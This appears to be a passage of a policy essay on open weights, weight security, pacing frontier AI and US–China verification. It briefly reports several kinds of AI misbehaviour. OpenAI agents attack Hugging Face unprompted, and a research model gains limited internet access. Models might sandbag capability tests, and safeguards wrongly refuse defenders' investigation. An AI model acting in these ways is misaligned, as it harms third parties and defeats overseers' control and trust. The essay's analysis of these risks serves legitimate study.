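| Group | Main alternatives if the weights stay private |
|---|---|
| Rival state | Its own laboratories, distillation, stealing the weights |
| Organised criminals | Accounts bought through intermediaries, other developers' open-weight models |
| Casual misusers | Free tools that need little skill |
| Defenders with small budgets | The developer's own service, if it accepts them, or other developers' open-weight models |

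Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns these differences into a mathematical model. A laboratory already has a powerful AI that is useful for both attack and defence, and it can choose one of four policies:

1. Keep the weights and give customers controlled access.
2. Give selected defenders access first, then publish the weights on a set date.
3. Publish the weights at once, with safeguards built in.
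4. Publish the weights at once, with minimal restrictions.

The model groups states, organised criminals and well-funded competitors together as "sophisticated adversaries". While the weights stay private, these adversaries and the defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. The wait follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of success in the next month is the same however long the search has already lasted. The rate *λ* fully determines the distribution, and the average wait is 1/*λ* years. In the baseline case, *λ* is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, an average wait of about 13 months, and 0.70 for defenders, about 17 months. Commey chose these rates as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones.

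If a rival state has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. If its total rate were 0.95 a year, with 0.55 from its own research and 0.40 from theft, perfect security at the American laboratory would leave only the research route and lengthen the state's average wait from 13 months to 22.

In Commey's model, restriction favours adversaries exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey measures access in discounted years, which count for less the further away they are. At the baseline discount rate of 35% a year, permanent access to the AI from today is worth 2.86 years. Under restriction, sophisticated adversaries get 2.09 and defenders 1.90. Restriction therefore reduces access for both groups in this example, but slightly more for defenders.

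### What does publication add?

Let *q* be how much the AI would help a group that had it. If the weights stay private, the chance that the group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). Publication helps only in that case, so on average it adds:

*q* × e^(−*λt*)

After one year, the baseline rates give:

| Group | Rate | What publication adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.39*q* |
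| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50*q* |
| Anyone with almost no other route | Near 0 | Nearly all of *q* |

The table assumes that the AI is equally useful to everyone, but in the baseline it is a little more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With the baseline values, publication adds 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders after a year, so defenders still gain more. After six months, however, it adds 0.68 for adversaries and 0.67 for defenders. Defenders start to gain more at about seven months. Someone who expects the next six months to decide a race could therefore use the same model to argue for secrecy.

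The exponential assumption is also reasonable for a gang looking for a leaked copy, since it may get lucky at any time. It is less suitable for a laboratory that is steadily catching up, because the laboratory's progress is more predictable. If the laboratory will match the American model in exactly six months, publication gives it the full benefit for those six months and nothing afterwards, whereas an exponential wait spreads the benefit over several years. The lag of four to seven months that British testers found for Chinese open-weight models in hacking is closer to the laboratory's case.

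The model's assumption that groups find substitutes independently doesn't always hold either. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, everyone with enough hardware got a substitute for many American models on the same day. Chinese open releases therefore reduce the disadvantage that American secrecy imposes on defenders, at least for tasks the Chinese models do well.

### Why this doesn't settle the question

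The formula shows who gains capability from publication, but not whether the world is better off. Casual misusers usually have the fewest alternatives, so they gain the most. Suppose a unit of capability prevents as much harm in a defender's hands as it causes in a sophisticated adversary's. If the model is equally useful to all three groups, the defenders' gain after a year exceeds the sophisticated adversaries' by 0.11*q*. Casual misusers gain nearly *q*, so they would cancel out that advantage if they did 11% as much harm per unit as sophisticated adversaries.

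Publication is also permanent, and the model includes a one-time penalty for this. Safeguards can reduce the harm from publication. Sophisticated adversaries can remove them, but many casual misusers won't bother or won't know how. The baseline assumes that built-in safeguards prevent 62% of casual misuse and make legitimate defensive work 13% less effective, so they can still be worth having.

Giving defenders the AI first helps only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders take five months or so on average, as in the baseline, a three-month head start has a 42% chance of working and a one-year head start has a 70% chance. But if defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months, even a one-year head start has only an 11% chance, and a longer one hardly helps. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos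 5 to organisations that look for flaws in important software resembles the first stage of this policy, though Anthropic did not promise to publish the weights afterwards.

In the baseline case, the defenders-first policy does best, narrowly ahead of publishing with safeguards. Commey tested how much this result depends on the assumptions by varying 13 inputs together. He ran the test with 2,048 combinations chosen from medium ranges, then repeated it with narrower and wider ranges. The table shows the share of combinations in which each policy came first.

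| Policy | Medium ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Publish with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defenders first | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With the narrow ranges, controlled access won only 7.7% of the time. Its share quadruples with the wide ranges only because the analyst considers more extreme possibilities. None of these percentages is the probability that a policy is right.

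The comparisons within the medium ranges are more informative. Controlled access won 25.3% of the time when adversaries were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% when they were fastest. It won 2.5% of the time when casual misuse was in its lowest quarter and 38.2% when misuse was in its highest. In this model, the harm ordinary people could do is a much more important reason for secrecy than the speed of a foreign rival. Debates about open weights that focus on China may therefore be about the group that secrecy affects least.

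Withholding a model's weights does little to slow a rival state that already has an adequate substitute. An American company that keeps a two-year-old model closed is probably denying China nothing. The company may still have good reasons unrelated to national rivalry, such as protecting its revenue or preventing casual misuse.

Some evidence suggests that secrecy can hinder defenders. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July attack because, as Commey recounts, their safeguards misclassified the evidence as an attack. The incident doesn't show how often this happens, and a developer could avoid it by giving trusted investigators a version with fewer restrictions.

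Published weights are more useful to some groups than to others. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which a government can easily find but a small hospital can't. Commey tested how delays in learning to use the weights affected the baseline case, and found that immediate publication with safeguards did better than the defenders-first policy only if defenders learned to use the weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries did.

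### Openness during a research race

All this concerns an AI that already exists. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, ask when a team would publish its work while it is still competing to build something better. A team can be a company or a country. It may share everything, nothing or something in between, such as the weights without the training data. Its progress has three parts:

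- what it achieves by itself
- what the wider community gives it if it publishes, such as bug fixes, improvements and a reputation that attracts staff
- what it learns from other teams' publications

Because the winner takes all, a team tries to maximise its lead over its best competitor rather than its own progress. It therefore publishes if the community's help improves its own position more than publishing improves that competitor's.

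Suppose that a leading American company is at 10 points and a Chinese laboratory is at 7. If the Chinese laboratory publishes, it gains 1 point from the community, while the leader gains only 0.2 because it already knows most of what is in the model. The gap falls from 3 points to 2.2, so the laboratory publishes. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude more generally that teams well behind the leader will publish, which fits the behaviour of DeepSeek and Moonshot. It fits Meta less well, since Meta's models trail the frontier on Amazon's tests, yet the company has closed and reopened them within a year. The chip shortage alone could also explain the Chinese releases.

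Suppose publication would give the leading American company 0.5 points, its American competitor 0.2 and the Chinese laboratory 1.5, raising their scores from 10, 9 and 7 to 10.5, 9.2 and 8.5. The company would publish, because its margin over its best competitor would grow from 1 point to 1.3. But America's lead over China would shrink from 3 points to 2, so the government might prefer secrecy. If a release would instead mainly help the American competitor, the company may want to keep secret something its government would rather see published, so a company's secrecy doesn't necessarily serve its country.

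The model leaves out misuse, revenue and the cost of computing. It treats more scientific progress as better for society, which someone worried about the dangers of a race would dispute. It also assumes each team knows how much everyone would gain from a release. With many teams, checking whether any stable outcome other than universal secrecy exists can take an impractical amount of computing, though the check is manageable for a handful of teams.

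### Marginal risk in a race

People who decide whether to publish a model often ask about its marginal risk. The idea, as applied to open weights, comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They recommend that anyone who studies a possible misuse should:

1. Describe the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
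3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied these steps to seven earlier studies, they found six incomplete. In their preliminary analysis, open models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools. Open models added considerably to the danger from fake sexual images, because people could adapt them to a particular victim and run them on a phone. The finding about software flaws applies to the models of early 2024, which were far less capable than Kimi K3.

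Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision. But if each side compares its new model with the other's last one, small increases add up. Williams and colleagues gave the same warning about companies' safety rules. Suppose Chinese and American companies take turns publishing a model every three months, each 10% more dangerous than the last. Every company can truthfully say that its release adds little, yet after eight releases in two years, the danger has more than doubled.

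Experts noticed this problem before the releases of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared it to boiling a frog slowly, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called judging an open release by the developer's previous one a "slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies have no shared baseline. Some compare a model with an earlier state of the world, others with their own last model or a competitor's, so a company under pressure can choose whichever makes its release look safest.

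Comparing a new open model only with existing models can hide how capable they all are, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows. Before publishing the model in August 2025, OpenAI tested its practical knowledge of dangerous biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. By that comparison, the release added almost nothing. But the best models on the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so free models with close to expert knowledge in this narrow area already existed.

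Comparing an open model with closed ones can also understate its danger. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most thorough checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier, and lighter ones for those well below it. This saves effort on harmless models, but in a fast race a model can fall well below the frontier without becoming less dangerous. Under this rule, an open model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview would have needed the most thorough checks in April 2026, but might need only light ones in 2027 if closed models had improved enough by then. It would still lack the monitoring and enforceable safeguards that closed models have.

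A fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do before any of these models existed, would at least show how much danger the models have added in total. The baseline could also account for better defences, since a hacking model does less harm once people have fixed the flaws it can find. It would not solve the collective action problem Anthropic described, because the danger would rise almost as fast if only one company stopped.

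### What secrecy protects

The main argument for withholding weights is that a company can publish them later but cannot take them back once they are out. In 2019 OpenAI waited 264 days between announcing GPT-2 and publishing its largest version. If it had found a serious danger during that time, it could have kept that version's weights private. Waiting is most useful when people can use the model through a service in the meantime, because they will find faults that would otherwise go unnoticed.

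Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, point out that websites can still remove a dangerous model after publication, which significantly hinders many casual misusers. Determined people will keep copies or find them elsewhere, so withdrawal works worst against the groups that could do the most damage. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, add that users can easily remove the safeguards from open weights, so tests of the original are a poor guide to modified copies. They would keep simple teaching models open and restrict frontier models to vetted organisations. Their tiers depend on what a model can do and what it is for, but not on whether a rival has published something similar. Commey argues that two equally capable models may need different treatment if a rival has published something similar to only one of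 them.

The calculation of substitutes leaves out the help that weights could give a rival in building its next model. A Chinese laboratory with the weights of a leading American model could use it to write code, run experiments and produce training material, and no American company could limit its use or close its account. The laboratory's research would probably speed up by less than Anthropic's has, because it has fewer chips to run the model and test ideas. Still, publishing a model that can do AI research would help a rival much more than publishing one that writes good advertisements.

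Mythos Preview is the best real example of what secrecy can achieve. If a Chinese open model did match it at building cyberattacks by September, secrecy kept this ability out of general circulation for about five months. That was long enough for a well-organised company to repair many flaws, but the delay depended on other developers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) had already noted that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release. The first company to reach an ability can therefore keep it secret only until the least cautious capable developer publishes a model that has it.

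### Can companies keep their weights secret?

Spies can still steal weights that are withheld from the public. A thief could then run the model without safeguards and without having done the research that produced it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could erase "potentially years" of technological advantage. That estimate looks too high for the United States and China at present, since China lags by months in most areas. The thief would also have only one model, and would fall behind again unless it could steal the next one or learn how to make it.

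Training methods may therefore be as valuable as weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) covers research, software and model outputs as well as weights, because a competitor could use any of them to build something similar. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND proposed. It is meant to protect against the most capable states' top-priority operations, which the standard compares to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard is intended partly for laboratories close to automating their own research, since by then a model would be worth more for doing research than as a product.

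The leading companies appear to be a long way from that standard. In December 2026, Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* relayed a report that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic below RAND's Level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not the best state hackers. The report is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than the assessments themselves. But in September, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI had used Claude to reach OpenAI's private code during security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). A company may guard its model weights more closely than its private code, but a state would also have more people and more time than a small security firm.

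Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. This is only modestly reassuring, because a government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it secret, and the victim might not know or might not want to tell its investors.

In the model of substitutes, theft helps states obtain a substitute sooner but doesn't help defenders such as hospitals. Weak security therefore makes it more likely that withholding weights will delay defenders longer than the rival. Companies still have reason to withhold them, because a state that steals a model will probably keep it from casual misusers, and the company may be able to stop the next theft.

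Better security would make withholding weights more effective against a rival, but much of it will come slowly. Bengio and colleagues think companies could make some improvements fairly quickly if they coordinated. Securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. Companies also lack the classified intelligence about threats that governments have. If the shortest AGI forecasts are right, the slower measures would come too late.

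## Can the leading side slow down without losing its lead?

The leading side can slow down for a while and still be ahead. But if the rival continues at full speed, a lead of four to seven months provides only that much extra time. A leader that wants more has to slow the rival too. In 2026, the heads of several American AI companies called for slower progress, and OpenAI twice paused part of its work. The American and Chinese governments began to talk about AI risks, but neither agreed to slow down.

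### Why a pause might backfire

Suppose the United States stopped training stronger models and China did not. Chinese companies would catch up within months and then move ahead. The most dangerous systems would still be built, a little later, in a country where Americans had no say over how carefully it was done. American safety researchers would by then be studying outdated models. If superhuman AI gave its first owner a lasting advantage, the United States could not regain its lead by resuming training. On this view, a pause by one side changes who takes the risk but does not reduce it. The blogger josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, accepts that a unilateral slowdown doesn't work and examines how the two countries could check on each other instead.

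The main reply is that a lead is valuable partly because it gives the leader time to slow down. A country seven months ahead can use some of that time to test its models, fix them and improve its security, and still finish first, which a country level with its rival can't do. People who want America to win because it would build AI more carefully are relying on this argument, since a leader that always goes as fast as possible doesn't take that extra care.

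They can still disagree about when to use the lead. A month of lead used in 2027 is no longer available in 2028, when the models may be more dangerous. But safety work done early can improve every later model, and a government that saves its lead for the final stage may not recognise that stage when it comes.

### How much time does a lead buy?

A simple calculation shows what the reply is worth. Measure progress in months of the leader's normal work. The leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of its normal pace, while the follower moves at a fraction *f* of that same pace. The gap closes by *f* − *s* each month, so the follower draws level after

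*T* = *L* / (*f* − *s*)

During that time the leader makes *sT* months' worth of progress. The slowdown has therefore given it (1 − *s*)*T* months that it would not otherwise have had. With a lead of six months, the results are:

| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Follower draws level after | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 100% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 100% | 12 months | 6 months |
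| Stopped | 75% | 8 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 75% | 24 months | 12 months |
| Stopped | 50% | 12 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 50% | Never | No limit |

If the follower keeps up its full pace, the extra time the leader can gain by slowing down always equals its lead. A gentle slowdown lasts longer than a full stop but gains no more time. Slowing the follower makes a much bigger difference, especially when the leader slows down rather than stops.

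The leader probably wouldn't want to use up its whole lead. Keeping a three-month lead would mean subtracting three from *L*, which would halve every figure in the table. The calculation also assumes that the follower's pace doesn't depend on the leader's. But a follower that learns from the leader's discoveries would slow down once there were fewer of them, as in Gan's model. Theft would have the opposite effect, because the follower could still gain by stealing from a leader that had paused.

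For a single company, *L* is its lead over its nearest competitor, which is probably American. The lead over China therefore matters only if a national slowdown covers all the leading American companies.

### The call to "pace the frontier"

In July 2026, employees of AI companies petitioned for the industry to pace frontier development. The head of Anthropic took up the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

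He had thought calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models, he argues, are good enough to study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By "pacing" he means giving companies time to make each model safe and outsiders time to confirm it, while training continues. His plan has three steps:

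1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

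*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. The calculation above shows why he needs these measures. Suppose America is seven months ahead and goes at half speed, taking two years to make one year's progress. China would still be behind at the end if it progressed at less than about 79% of the normal American pace. With a lead of four months, China would have to be below about 67%. Gaining the extra year therefore requires slowing Chinese progress by a fifth to a third, not stopping it.

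But Amodei goes further and says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. In the model, this is true only if China slows down as much as America does. Otherwise the lead shrinks every month, even if it lasts long enough to be useful.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He would still seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three chip bills that Amodei supports. One is the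 Chip Security Act. The version senators introduced in 2025 would have required exported advanced chips to have a way of confirming their location. This could help enforce export controls and, later, an agreement.

### Who objects to the plan?

Both governments at first suspected that a slowdown would help the other side. Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Beijing has the better case, since Amodei openly wants to restrict China's chips, while nothing in his plan would obviously help China overtake the US. But Trump could point out that a speed limit would slow American companies immediately, whereas chip controls take time to work and may be evaded.

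The most common domestic complaint is about who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but says every part of his plan would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the industry and preparing to go public. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the officials who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those officials have power only because the government requires banks to admit them. He also expects evaluators to be paid far less than the engineers they work beside and eventually to apply for jobs at the company.

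Anthropic's arrangement with METR since October partly answers Karpf. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. But the arrangement is still voluntary, so it does not meet his main objection. A government that relied on such evaluators to enforce a speed limit would need the legal power to keep them in place after the company no longer wanted them.

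Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Amodei's plan is not cautious enough. In his view, it assumes that careful management can make AI safe, and he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". But he agrees with Amodei that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to restrain China.

OpenAI's response was friendlier. Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the September proposal, according to Karpf, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside assessors. Support is scarcer outside the industry. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Companies may also find it easy to praise a slowdown that depends on a law Congress has not passed.

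### What happened when OpenAI paused?

OpenAI's two pauses are the closest thing to an experiment on this question. On 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it announced that it would stop some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that, as a result, frontier training now runs without live internet access and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

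The pauses did no visible harm to OpenAI's competitive position. Its customers could keep using its existing models, and by December its GPT-6.2 Astra was among the strongest models sold to the public. Nobody has reported that a Chinese company overtook OpenAI or that customers left because of the pauses.

This is weak evidence about a longer slowdown, because the pauses were so short. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a developer that stood still for 11 days would give up about 7% in the length of task its AI could complete:

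2^(11/109) ≈ 1.07

In practice, nobody could detect a difference that small. A six-month stop at the same rate would make a difference of about a factor of three. OpenAI may also have used the break for planning and data work it would have had to do anyway, so 11 days of lost training might have set it back by less than 11 days.

The pauses show that a leading company can stop its most important work on short notice and start again. That matters for any agreement, since a limit is useless if companies can't obey it. But OpenAI stopped because of its own security problem, and it did not have to hold back a model that seemed to be working while a rival carried on.

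### Slowing the rival down

If a leader's extra time depends so much on the follower's pace, the obvious alternative to slowing down alone is to hinder the follower. Amodei wants to do this through chip controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, points out that his argument makes strict controls a condition for any American slowdown. By his reasoning, if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, the United States can accept one only if China slows down too.

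Rhodium Group estimates how far controls could widen the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and what is available to Chinese companies:

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Let China rent chips through large American cloud companies | 7 times | 3 to 5 times |
| Enforce strict controls and withdraw H200 licences | 12 times | 5 to 17 times |

The range for 2030 depends on how quickly China increases its own chip production. In the second scenario, strict enforcement would double the 2027 gap, which would otherwise be about sixfold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, doubling the gap adds nearly five months to the lead. That would be substantial compared with today's lead, but the estimate assumes that Chinese companies lack only chips.

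Opponents such as Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, argue that tighter controls push China to build its own chips sooner and reduce the influence America gains by supplying them. By Rhodium Group's figures, that risk matters mainly late in the decade. If AI becomes able to improve itself in 2027, the gap in 2030 may matter little. If that takes until 2032, tighter controls could have sped up Chinese chip production and shortened the American lead by the time the United States most wanted to use it. Rhodium Group itself expects a muddle instead of either scenario, with Washington half-enforcing its rules for fear of Chinese retaliation.

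### Could the threat of sabotage keep both sides in check?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a harsher method in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced an AI that could dominate them. Since each side knows this, neither should try for sole control of superintelligence. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already exists in outline.

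The threatened state could start with spying and then covertly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues propose making the standoff more stable by telling rivals in advance which actions would provoke which response, and by building large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They combine deterrence with export controls and efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

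Katzke and Futerman start from the same danger of a preventive attack but see it as a reason not to race, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to use it to keep the peace. Several differences from nuclear deterrence make this doubtful:

- **The trigger is hard to see.** Everyone can tell that a nuclear missile has landed. A state would have to attack an AI project before it succeeded, on the basis of guesses about software inside a rival's laboratory. It could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.
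- **Sabotage may achieve only a delay.** A developer can keep copies of the weights elsewhere and start the run again, so the attacker would have to keep succeeding.
- **An attack could lead to war.** Americans would probably treat the bombing of a data centre in Virginia as an attack on their country, whatever warnings China had given.
- **The leader may become hard to sabotage.** An AI that is very good at hacking would also help its owner to defend its networks. The follower's threat could lose its force just when the leader was about to finish.

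The last of these also gives the follower a reason to strike early, which is destabilizing. However, cyberattacks are less likely than bombs to start a war, and a state that expected even a few months of disruption might decide that a secret dash for superintelligence isn't worth attempting. The threat is therefore more likely to slow a very large, visible project than steady progress spread across several companies. It also doesn't make the models that companies build in the meantime any safer.

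### What could an agreement check?

An agreement would avoid these dangers if each side could tell whether the other was keeping to it. The best way to check is to monitor hardware, because advanced chips come from very few factories and running large numbers of them takes a great deal of electricity.

| What inspectors would check | How | How a cheat might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Records from factories and customs; chips that report their location | Smuggling, or secret domestic production |
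| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Many small sites, or work hidden in ordinary data centres |
| Training runs | Logs, and copies of the weights saved at intervals | Calling training something else |

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes the last method. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The developer would later have to show inspectors a training record that matched the fingerprints, and the inspectors could repeat small parts of the training to confirm it. The inspectors would learn which rules the developer had followed without having to watch the whole run. The developer would still have to trust the inspectors, or their equipment, with valuable secrets.

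A run of 10²⁶ operations is fairly easy to find. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the run would keep about 32,000 of them busy for 90 days and draw roughly 45 megawatts with cooling. Algorithmic progress makes the same ability much easier to hide later. If the necessary compute fell sixfold a year, it would take:

| Year | H100s needed for 90 days | Power |
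|---|---|---|
| Now | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| One year later | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |
| Two years later | 900 | 1.2 megawatts |

A fixed limit on compute would become less useful every year, so an agreement would have to keep lowering it. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would already fall below a limit of 10²⁶ operations. Limits on capability would avoid this problem, but inspectors would need access to every model, including those that companies never release, and developers could train a model to do badly on capability tests.

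Reinforcement learning is especially hard to police. A model being trained this way spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when serving customers, so inspectors who saw only that a data centre was busy could confuse the two.

Published weights would leave another gap in an agreement to slow down. A company or government could download Kimi K3 and train it further on hardware that inspectors didn't know about, using far less compute than it took to build the original. Each stronger model published before the agreement took effect would provide a better starting point. To limit the pace of progress, both countries would therefore have to decide whether developers could keep publishing their strongest models, which Beijing currently permits and Washington encourages.

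The leading country could slow down safely even if inspections were imperfect. Suppose both countries checked the largest data centres every month, and each could return to full speed if it found the other cheating. A country that cheated at those sites would gain about a month before it was caught. A leader seven months ahead could lose that month and still be ahead, so its lead would make an imperfect agreement safer for it. The follower has no lead to protect it, so if it suspected cheating, it would fear falling even further behind.

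Another obstacle, according to Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), is that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They think the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that binds both countries. Chip controls would then be something to trade, whereas Amodei would keep them in place while seeking coordination. The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang, whom Stan quotes, finds Amodei's position contradictory. Controls can help secure a deal only if Washington is prepared to lift them, because Beijing gains little by agreeing to slow down if they will stay whatever it does.

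### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The US and Chinese governments first agreed to talk about AI in November 2023, and met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, at trade talks in Manhattan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

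Such a system might be used in cases like a recent near-miss involving a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. Two days before the Manhattan talks, CNN reported that an American military analyst had used a chatbot to study the ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran, and American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. Wang Zhiyuan, a commentator on the Chinese site Huxiu, thinks the incident helped to produce the agreement, but neither government has linked the two.

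After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, each government published its own account of the outcome. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese wording.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
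| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

These differences are mostly cosmetic, but the vocabulary could cause trouble in an emergency, because a Chinese official who received a warning about "super intelligence" might imagine something far more alarming than a faulty chatbot. The White House had announced that both leaders would use the new term, yet the Chinese government kept to "AI". A more serious problem is that, as Berkowitz noted, neither side has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel. By mid-November the governments had also not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

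In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the November talks to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Shared testing methods would help with an agreement, because the two sides can't limit a model's ability until they agree how to measure it. But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

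Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account does not mention the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described the next day, so the public evidence for it comes from the American side. Bessent also referred only to "major" military actions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum safety guardrails, but neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account confirms it.

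Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global AI regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Keeping chip controls out of the talks makes it easier to agree on a hotline, but it leaves negotiators little to bargain with over the pace of AI, because any serious limit on that pace would have to cover computing power.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Rules for the incident channel would be a modest result, but they would give each government some practice in telling the other about its failures, which any agreement to slow down would also require.
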